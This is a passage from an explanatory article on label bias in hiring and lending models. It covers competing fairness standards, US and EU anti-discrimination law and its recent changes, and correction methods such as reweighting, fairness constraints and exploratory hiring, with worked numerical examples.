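5. Train a model to predict group membership from the features. If it succeeds, deleting the group variable will not remove label bias.
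6. Train the hiring model and compare its gap with the gap in the records. For decisions that look wrong, search for the training labels they depend on and check those records by hand.
7. Calculate how many wrong labels or missing applicants would overturn the fairness result, and compare that number with the errors found in the second and third checks.
8. Trace the test set as carefully as the training set. If it is a random part of the same file, have assessors who did not write the original labels judge a new sample that includes people the company would normally reject.

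## Which standard a model should be held to

An employer that completes all eight checks and learns where a gap came from must still decide what the model should do about it. One view is that a model should predict as accurately as possible and that policy should deal with inequality. Another is that a model should treat groups as equal in the relevant ability unless someone shows that they are not. Legislators and courts have had to choose between similar positions, and US federal policy has changed sharply since April 2025.

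### Accurate estimates and one cut-off

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that it is often best to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, set a cut-off for acceptable risk, and apply it to everyone. In their view, this approach follows widely accepted legal standards, and a well-chosen cut-off serves the welfare of every group.

An accurate estimate may need to account for group membership. Among people with similar criminal records, women generally go on to commit fewer violent crimes than men, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk and can lead judges to treat them too harshly. Wisconsin therefore adopted separate risk tools for men and women.

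Corbett-Davies and Goel reject both demographic parity and equalised odds as requirements, because a correct model can fail them when groups really differ in risk. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with more than a 25% risk of default, and its estimates are right for everyone. In group A, 800 applicants have a 10% risk and 200 have a 40% risk. In group B, 500 applicants have a 10% risk and 500 have a 40% risk. The bank approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B. Among people who would repay, it refuses 14% in group A (120 of 840) and 40% in group B (300 of 750). To equalise those error rates, it would have to approve some high-risk applicants in group B or refuse some low-risk ones in group A.

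Their position does not require trusting every record. They warn that biased labels corrupt the estimates and that this problem has no easy solution. One remedy they mention is to predict arrests for violent crime instead of minor offences, although later research found that race affects arrests for violent crime too. They also accept that a bank could have good reason to hold groups to different standards, such as spreading wealth more evenly over time. The bank would then change its cut-off but not its estimates of risk.

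### Two assumptions about what records mean

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) trace such disputes to unstated assumptions about how data relate to people. They distinguish three "spaces". The construct space contains the qualities a decision should depend on, such as a college applicant's perseverance. The observed space contains what a college can measure, such as a score on a perseverance questionnaire. The decision space contains the outcomes, such as admission. Nobody can observe the construct space, so any claim that a decision is fair depends on an assumption about it.

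One assumption is "what you see is what you get", meaning that records preserve the real differences between people. Let d be how much two people differ in the relevant qualities and d̂ how much their records differ. The assumption is that, for every pair of people,

|d − d̂| ≤ ε

where ε is a small number such as 0.01. The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that all groups have similar abilities for the task. If their records differ, the difference must then come from how the records arose.

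*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives simpler versions that allow no deviation. With T for the intended label and Y for the recorded one, they amount to:

What you see is what you get: Y = T for everyone

We're all equal: P(T = 1 | G = A) = P(T = 1 | G = B)

*Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out that the two assumptions contradict each other when recorded outcomes differ between groups. Both can also be false, since a gap may be partly real and partly an error in the records.

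Friedler and colleagues call a decision process fair if people who are similar in the construct space get similar decisions. They show that developers can guarantee this only if the recorded data accurately reflect the construct space. Methods that equalise results between groups instead need the assumption that the groups are alike in the construct space. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that the supposed conflict between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups is a disagreement about these assumptions. For example, a college that prefers one of two applicants with equal scores because of her group may still be trying to treat similar people alike, if it believes the score was harder for her to get.

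### How the assumption changes a loan decision

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers from each of two groups, half strong applicants and half weaker ones. It earns $300 on each repaid loan and loses $700 on each default, so lending pays if the chance of repayment is at least 70%. The last column assumes that the groups are equal and that the records understate both kinds of borrower in group B by the same proportion.

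| | Group A, recorded | Group B, recorded | Group B, if the groups are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment by 500 strong applicants | 95% | 76% | 95% |
| Repayment by 500 weaker applicants | 75% | 60% | 75% |
| Profit from lending to the weaker applicants | $25,000 | −$50,000 | $25,000 |

If the records are right, the lender should refuse group B's weaker applicants, since lending to 500 of them would lose $50,000. If the groups are equal, refusing them is a mistake that costs $25,000 and denies loans to 375 people who would have repaid.

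Lending to these applicants is profitable if errors in the records account for at least two thirds of the 15-point gap, so the lender does not have to pick an assumption on principle. If the lender suspects uneven deadlines, as in the earlier example of the bank clerks, it can recalculate the rates.

Suppose it does this and 60% turns out to be correct, because employers pay group B less. People can still disagree about whether to make the loans. Refusing them means that the employers' discrimination also deprives members of group B of credit. Approving them costs the lender money, and 200 of the 500 borrowers default, which may leave them worse off. A government could guarantee the loans, or the lender could accept a lower cut-off for group B. Either would need the 60% estimate to work out the cost, which is a good reason to keep predictions accurate even when the aim is to reduce inequality.

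Someone could still maintain that the groups have equal potential, since they might repay equally often if employers paid them equally. Evidence about present ability does not refute that claim. Friedler and colleagues raise this difficulty with college admissions, where someone has to decide at what point in a person's life to measure ability.

### Measures that preserve or transform bias

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, classify fairness measures by how they handle existing inequality. In practice, a measure is "bias preserving" if a model that copies the recorded labels perfectly would always pass it. Equalised odds is one example, which is why the model that copied the managers' decisions passed. Demographic parity is "bias transforming", because the copying model fails whenever the recorded rates differ between groups.

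Wachter and colleagues argue that EU non-discrimination law is meant to change society and "level the playing field" as well as to stop current discrimination. The law also covers indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful only if its user can justify it. A model that passes a bias-preserving test may still reproduce an old disadvantage, so it can create an initial case of discrimination that its user must answer. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend bias-transforming measures for decisions about individuals.

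The classification is a useful warning against treating equalised odds as neutral, but the recommendation is open to several objections. A duty to justify a disadvantage still allows those that can be justified, and a lender with sound evidence of risk might meet that duty. The classification also takes the label as given. If a developer replaces a biased label with a good one, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with medical spending, a "bias-preserving" measure no longer preserves the old error. Demographic parity is also flawed, because an employer can satisfy it while choosing carelessly in one group, and because it gives a distorted result when people are missing from the test data.

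EU law also limits how far an employer may go to equalise results. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically promoted women over equally qualified men in fields where women were underrepresented. A developer might satisfy a fairness measure by adding a fixed preference for one group, which could raise the same problem, although the measure itself does not prescribe such a preference.

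### Biased performance ratings in US law

US courts faced this problem in employment cases long before employers used machine learning. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a company required a high school diploma or a passing test score for better jobs. The Supreme Court noted that Black workers had long received an inferior education in segregated schools. It ruled that the company could not use requirements that disproportionately excluded Black workers and had no significant relation to job performance, even if it did not intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability, and Congress wrote it into statute in 1991.

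A claim has three steps. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity.

An employer's defence usually needs some measure of job performance, and a prejudiced measure could justify a prejudiced practice. The 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law) adopted with three other federal bodies, address this problem. An employer can defend a selection test by showing that its scores correlate with a "criterion" such as supervisors' ratings. The criterion serves the same purpose as the recorded labels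 in a machine-learning test set.

The Guidelines warn that supervisors' ratings may be biased. They tell employers to develop rating methods and instructions carefully, and to examine every criterion for anything that would unfairly alter a group's scores. They call for particular care when the groups' results differ significantly. In the two-group example, a model that copied the managers' decisions would correlate perfectly with their ratings, but the employer should investigate the ratings before relying on them because of the 15-point gap.

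### Weaker federal enforcement since April 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). That December the Justice Department rescinded parts of its own rules on discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, arguing that the law behind them forbids only intentional discrimination.

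The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further on 9 June 2026. Its opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which the EEOC had requested, concludes that the EEOC's approach is unconstitutional. The Office argues that if employers are liable for unequal results alone, they will make decisions based on race to avoid lawsuits. It would treat a disparity only as possible evidence of intentional discrimination.

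Under the opinion, aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks are presumed to be related to the job, and an employer needs only a reasonable business purpose to use them. The opinion calls the Guidelines' validation rules unlawful and criticizes them for listing 34 "essential" items of documentation for studies that compare a test with job performance. An employer that followed the opinion could skip such a study, and would then have no legal reason under the Guidelines to check whether its performance ratings were biased.

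In the opinion, the Office also objects to separate EEOC rules on affirmative action, which told employers to consider the effects of "discrimination by other persons or institutions". It argues that this makes employers respond to disparities they did not cause. In the earlier internship example, the two sides would disagree about the 20 points of the 25-point hiring gap that came from other companies' decisions.

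In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, defends the older approach. She replies that the law protects every group and forbids only unjustified disparities, so an employer can keep any requirement the job needs if no less discriminatory alternative exists. She cites a 2021 settlement for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test. There was no evidence that the test measured anything the job required, and many of the women had already done such work successfully. She argues that the same rule gives employers a reason to check whether AI hiring tools work.

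The two sides partly disagree about facts. The Office's main example of pressure on employers is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against New Haven because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. The case shows that fear of a lawsuit can lead an employer to discriminate, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

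The opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that it leaves private lawsuits and state-law claims in place. The opinion describes the Uniform Guidelines as still in effect. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind "decades-old guidelines" on hiring. These are probably the Uniform Guidelines.

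Other federal safeguards have gone too. In October 2026 the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It also ended a requirement, in place since 1966, that companies with at least 100 employees report the sex and race of their workers by job category. The agency proposed this change in July, saying the data were unnecessary for enforcement and burdensome to collect (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*), and approved it 2–1 in December (NPR, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). Without these reports, the agency loses a source of information on workforce gaps that does not depend on someone filing a complaint.

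### New York City and the European Union

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that screen candidates with an automated tool to publish the results of an audit. An independent auditor must test the tool within the year before its use and calculate impact ratios by sex, by race and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require evidence that the tool predicts job performance. An impact ratio uses no labels, so biased ratings cannot distort it, but pooling different jobs can, as the pymetrics results showed. A ratio of 0.7 also does not show whether the employer can justify the gap.

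Article 10 of the EU's AI Act (2024) regulates the data used to train and test high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring and credit. Developers must state their assumptions about what the data are meant to measure, which should expose any difference between the recorded and intended labels. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, but an accurate payroll file could meet all three requirements and still contain a pay gap.

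Article 10 therefore also requires developers to look for and act against biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, especially where a system's output affects its future input. It allows developers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for this purpose under strict conditions. But it does not define which disparities count as prohibited discrimination, so developers must consult the law that Wachter and colleagues interpret. The Act originally required these duties to begin on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit.

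### What evidence can settle

Evidence can settle much of this dispute. Checking the labels against an outside measure can often show how much of a recorded gap is real. If that measure is sound and shows a real difference in present ability, assuming the groups are equal will produce wrong predictions. Researchers could also study whether employers adopt quotas when they fear disparate-impact claims, and whether they do so less when enforcement weakens.

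Evidence cannot determine who should pay for an injustice that the decision-maker did not commit, or whether a college should reward developed ability or potential. It also cannot say what to assume while it is still missing. In the loan example, suppose the lender must decide now, and believes with probability p that the groups are equal and otherwise that its records are right. Its expected profit from lending to group B's weaker applicants is

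$25,000 × p − $50,000 × (1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above two thirds, so a lender that cares only about profit should refuse them unless it is fairly confident that its records are wrong. The threshold would be lower for someone who also counts the harm of refusing 375 people who would have repaid, and higher for someone more worried about the harm that default does to borrowers.

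## Correcting labels, models and tests

A lender or employer that finds out how its records went wrong can correct the labels, the model or the test. The choice depends partly on access to data. *ABCFair* notes that outsiders cannot change the training data behind a private model, and that setting a separate cut-off for each group requires knowing every applicant's group, which is often impossible. A single correction may not last if the original cause of the errors continues.

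### New labels and new weights

The most direct remedy is to train on a better label, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they replaced medical spending with chronic conditions. If the records contain no better label, an employer can ask new assessors to judge old applications again. In the two-group example, all 150 errors are among the 650 group B applicants whom managers marked unsuitable, but an employer with real files would not know that. Rechecking only those 650 could raise group B's suitability rate but not lower it, whatever the true rate was. The assessors should therefore review applicants from both groups, including some marked suitable and some marked unsuitable, without seeing names or the old ratings.

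Some fairness methods change labels automatically. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, warn that the law may prohibit this as training on falsified data. Their own method leaves the labels alone and changes how much each record counts in training. To equalise the rates of favourable predictions when group B is at a disadvantage, it works like this:

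1. Set a number λ to 0 and train a model on the records.
2. Take group B's rate of favourable predictions and subtract the overall rate.
3. Multiply the result by a small step size and subtract it from λ, so that λ rises if group B's rate is too low.
4. Give each favourable record in group B a weight of e^λ / (1 + e^λ) and each unfavourable one a weight of 1 / (1 + e^λ). Records in group A have a weight of 1/2.
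5. Retrain the model with these weights and repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

In an earlier example, each of 1,000 applicants from group B had a 0.65 probability of being qualified, but managers recorded only 455 as suitable. When λ reaches 0.8, the weights are 0.69 and 0.31, and the learned probability rises from 0.455 to

0.69 × 455 / (0.69 × 455 + 0.31 × 545) = 0.65

The method settles there because group A's rate is also 0.65, so this version assumes that the groups are equally qualified. Jiang and Nachum also assume that labellers stay as close to the truth as their bias allows, and that bias therefore lowers the odds of a favourable label by the same factor for everyone in the group. Managers who overlook 30% of qualified people lower the probabilities by a constant factor instead. With the same weights, an applicant from group B whose true probability is 0.9 would get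 a corrected estimate of 0.79, and one at 0.4 would get 0.46.

If a person's chance of being missing from the data depends only on group and label, selection bias changes the odds by a constant factor, so reweighting can reverse it exactly. Favier and colleagues re-examined Wick and colleagues' simulations and found that a standard form of reweighting corrected selection bias but not label bias.

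Reweighting can miss bias in the labels when another bias in the data offsets it. Blum and Stangl describe a case in which a quarter of each group is qualified. Suppose group B has 800 members, 200 of them qualified. The file is missing 400 of the 600 unqualified members, and managers give unfavourable labels to 100 of the qualified ones. That leaves 100 favourable labels among 400 people, or 25%, the same as in group A. Reweighting therefore makes no correction, even though half of the qualified people in group B have the wrong label.

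### Requiring equal true positive rates

A developer can also leave the records unchanged and restrict the model. Equal opportunity, one half of equalised odds, requires the groups to have equal true positive rates. Blum and Stangl prove that, under certain conditions, the model that makes the fewest errors on biased records among models that satisfy equal opportunity is also the most accurate model on the true labels.

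The example of 1,000 applicants in each group, all with a 0.65 probability of being qualified, shows why.

| Decision | Errors against the records | Errors against the true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accept group A, reject group B | 805 | 1,000 |
| Accept everyone | 895 | 700 |
| Reject everyone | 1,105 | 1,300 |

Ordinary training produces the model in the first row. Equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, rules out that model because its rates would be 100% in group A and 0% in group B. Under this constraint, the model can reject group B only if it also rejects group A. That would increase error on group A, whose labels are accurate, so the model accepts everyone.

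This works only if group A is large enough. If group B had 4,000 members, rejecting everyone would cause 2,470 recorded errors and accepting everyone 2,530, so the requirement would lead to the worst of the three decisions. For label bias alone, the condition is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2v) − η] > 0

Here r is group B's share of the population, η is the best rule's error rate, and v is the share of qualified group B members whom managers overlook. If group B makes up at most a quarter of the population and η is below a third, the condition holds for any v below 100%.

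Blum and Stangl also assume that the best rule accepts the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in both. The managers' errors must be unrelated to applicants' features, and the developer needs unlimited data and a model that can treat the groups differently. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extend the result to other kinds of data and models, but they still assume that the best model is fair to begin with.

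Requiring equalised odds does not recover the best model when labels are biased, because a correct model violates it when tested against the recorded labels. Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity, and they are right when qualified people are missing from the data. But if only the labels are wrong, the errors do not change whom a rule accepts, so under Blum and Stangl's assumptions the best rule would satisfy demographic parity.

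### Labels that are wrong in both directions

In Blum and Stangl's model, managers underrate people but never overrate them. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021) show in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* that requiring equal true positive rates can do harm when labels contain both kinds of error.

Suppose group A's labels are all correct, but group B's are wrong for 30% of qualified people and 30% of unqualified people. If each group has 1,000 people and 500 are qualified, group B's labels record 500 people as suitable, of whom 150 are unqualified. A perfect model accepts only 350 of those 500, so its measured true positive rate is 70% in group B and 100% in group A. To equalise the measured rates, the employer must accept unqualified people from group B or reject qualified people from group A.

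Wang and colleagues tested this on the *Adult* dataset by reversing 30% of the women's labels and leaving the men's unchanged. Requiring equal true positive rates for men and women lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 73.0% for men and from 91.6% to 88.3% for women. The false positive rate for men rose from 46.8% to 84.3%, so the model could barely distinguish positive from negative cases among men.

A developer who knows the error rates can correct the training penalty instead. Let v be the share of qualified people whom managers mark unsuitable and w the share of unqualified people whom they mark suitable. If ℓ(1) and ℓ(0) are the penalties for a prediction when the true label is favourable and unfavourable, the corrected penalty for someone recorded as suitable is

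[(1 − w) × ℓ(1) − v × ℓ(0)] / (1 − v − w)

For people recorded as unsuitable, the formula is the same but with v and w swapped and the penalties exchanged. With v = 0.3 and w = 0, each "suitable" record counts as 1.43 favourable records and −0.43 unfavourable ones, while "unsuitable" records count as usual. The 455 suitable and 545 unsuitable applicants then count as 650 and 350, which are the true numbers. Unlike reweighting, this correction is right on average for applicants of any strength. But if the employer wrongly set v to 0.4, it would count 758 applicants as qualified. Wang and colleagues estimate the error rates from the noisy data, and an employer could also estimate them from a sample that new assessors have judged.

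### Fair only to the people on record

Equalising rates can also fail when every label is correct but some people are missing from the data. The earlier bank accepted strong and middling applicants from group A but only strong ones from group B. Suppose it trains a model that follows the same rule. The model approves every past borrower who repaid, in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity on the bank's records. But it approves only 680 of the 760 applicants in group A who would repay (89%) and 380 of the 760 in group B (50%).

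In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) use "residual unfairness" to mean the gap that remains after a developer has equalised the measured rates. They prove that, under certain conditions, this gap disadvantages the same group that the old decisions treated more harshly.

They also trained a model on New York's stop-and-frisk records to predict who was carrying a weapon. They set its cut-offs so that it would target 11% of the innocent people who had been stopped in each racial group. Applied to the city's whole population, the same cut-offs would target an estimated 11% of innocent white people, 14% to 15% of innocent Black people and 20% of innocent white Hispanic people.

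Kallus and Zhou estimated the citywide rates by giving more weight to stops from combinations of race and police precinct that were underrepresented in the records. This assumes that the people police stopped were otherwise like everyone else of the same race in the same precinct. The assumption is doubtful because the records include the officers' reasons for suspicion. Rambachan and Roth found bias reversal in records from the same programme, but they assumed that officers also acted on information missing from the records.

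A lender can use the same weighting if it has kept the applications it rejected. But the weighting would not help this bank with group B's middling applicants, because the bank lent to none of them and so has no loans to weight.

### Restricting a model to stated criteria

In their admissions experiment, Isley and colleagues tried a different remedy by limiting what the model could learn from. They compared models trained on text embeddings with models trained on a rubric of 396 measures. As before, the officers' original scores count as the true scores, and the training scores include an added advantage for men.

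The researchers built the rubric from the school's scoring guide and from watching officers at work. Transcripts supplied 335 of the measures, recommendation letters 39, essays 14 and résumés 8. The measures included grades in particular courses, years of work in different sectors and the strength of a recommender's endorsement. A language model extracted these measures from each application. When a preliminary model disagreed sharply with the officers, the researchers looked for relevant information they had missed.

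They also tested other ways to remove gender from the embeddings, and admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predictions from each model.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove names, pronouns and similar cues | The embeddings still reveal gender, so the model can reproduce the bias |
| Average the predictions for male and female versions of an application | No gap between the two versions, but far fewer women and a weaker class than with the rubric |
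| Remove everything in the embeddings that correlates with gender | Some bias remains, and the class has lower true scores than with the rubric |
| Use only the rubric | Almost no gap between the two versions, the most balanced class and the highest true scores |

Averaging did poorly because the embedding model slightly favoured women even when the researchers added no bias. This preference was probably a proxy for relevant qualifications that the embeddings did not capture, since the officers' scores did not differ significantly by gender among applicants with similar rubric measures. Averaging cancelled the preference and so penalised qualified women.

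Changing the test labels reversed the ranking of the models. Embedding models predicted the biased scores more accurately than rubric models did, but the true scores less accurately. Combining both sets of inputs also improved predictions of the biased scores but made predictions of the true scores less accurate.

The rubric had a built-in advantage, because the researchers derived it from the guide that the officers used to produce the "true" scores. A second experiment partly addressed this problem by using first-year grades in core quantitative courses as the truth, for students who had enrolled in 2024. The rubric models again chose students with better actual results, although the experiment could not include rejected applicants.

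A rubric does not prevent every kind of label bias. In another test, the researchers raised the scores of business, economics and engineering majors, most of whom were men. The rubric included applicants' majors, so the models that used it learned the unfair preference. They still admitted more women than the embedding models did, but once the bias was large enough, the classes they chose had lower true scores than the embedding models' classes. Developing a good rubric also takes considerable time and expertise. Models that used a random tenth of the inputs still had almost no gender bias, but they chose weaker classes.

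### Why a correction can look like a failure

A developer who corrects the training data but keeps the old test may reject a remedy that worked. Jiang and Nachum's results show how test labels affect the evaluation. The figures for the first three datasets come from the version of their method designed for demographic parity.

| Task | Test labels | Accuracy of the ordinary model | Accuracy after reweighting |
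|---|---|---|---|
| Income (*Adult*) | From the same records as the training labels | 85.9% | 83.5% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | From the same records | 68.5% | 64.6% |
| High-crime communities | From the same records | 88.4% | 69.9% |
| Handwritten digits | Correct | 88.2% | 96.2% |

For the digits, the researchers changed a random 20% of the training labels to "2" and left the test labels unchanged. They also set the method to predict "2" at its true rate of 10%. In the other three rows, nobody knows how much of the lost accuracy was agreement with biased labels. The large drop in accuracy for high-crime communities might instead mean that the groups' true rates differ and the method should not have equalised them.

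An employer can resolve this with a better test, which may need only a modest sample. Suppose new assessors judge 200 random applicants from each group in the two-group example. They would find about 30 qualified people whom the managers had overlooked, all in group B. On this sample, the correct model would outscore the one that copies the managers. Judging 400 applications costs much less than relabelling all 2,000, so it makes sense to correct the test first. The employer should use separate samples to estimate the managers' error rates and to test the corrected model. It can then compare remedies, which matters because Legast and colleagues found that different remedies suit different kinds of bias.

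### Accepting people the model would reject

New assessors can reassess a rejected loan application, but they cannot observe whether the applicant would have repaid. A lender can find out only by lending to some applicants its model rejects.

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied this approach with records from a Fortune 500 company that was hiring for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs. It compared the company's recruiters with two algorithms for choosing whom to interview. An ordinary algorithm picked the applicants most likely to be hired. An exploring algorithm ranked applicants by the top of the plausible range for that probability. If one applicant's chance is between 25% and 35% and another's is between 10% and 40%, the ordinary algorithm ranks the first applicant higher and the exploring algorithm ranks the second higher. Each interview's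 outcome is then added to the training data, which narrows the range for similar applicants.

| | Black and Hispanic share of interviews | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms also selected more women than the recruiters did. The exploring algorithm chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, even when it had no information about race, ethnicity or gender.

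The algorithms never chose real interviewees, so Li and colleagues had to estimate the hiring rates. For applicants the company had not interviewed, they used the outcomes of similar applicants it had interviewed. The estimates could be wrong if recruiters had picked better applicants for reasons missing from the file. To check, the researchers used the random assignment of applicants to recruiters. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that the recruiters had little useful extra information.

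The label is a weaker part of the study. "Hired" means the company made an offer and the applicant accepted, so interviewers' prejudice would affect it. The researchers also had performance ratings and promotions for a small number of employees. These were more closely related to the algorithms' scores than to the scores of a model trained to imitate the recruiters. However, managers' prejudice could also affect ratings and promotions.

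A lender could explore by approving a few applicants at random. If it lent to 40 of group B's 400 middling applicants, about 30 would repay. If it gained $300 on each repaid loan and lost $700 on each default, it would earn about $2,000 in total. Forty loans to weak applicants, of whom 40% would repay, would lose about $12,000. With 40 loans, the estimate of a 75% repayment rate would also have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and reducing that to 5 points would take about 300 loans.

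Mistakes can harm other people as well as the bank. An applicant who gets an unexpected interview risks little more than time, but a borrower who defaults may end up with debts and a damaged credit record. A judge who releases defendants to learn how they behave may put other people at risk. When interview places are limited, each exploratory interview also displaces someone with a higher predicted score.

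A lender could tell all applicants that it approves some loans at random, let them decline the offer, and absorb part of the loss from any defaults. Consent helps, but if only some applicants agree, their results may not apply to the rest. Without randomly approved loans, the errors harm the middling applicants in group B who would have repaid.
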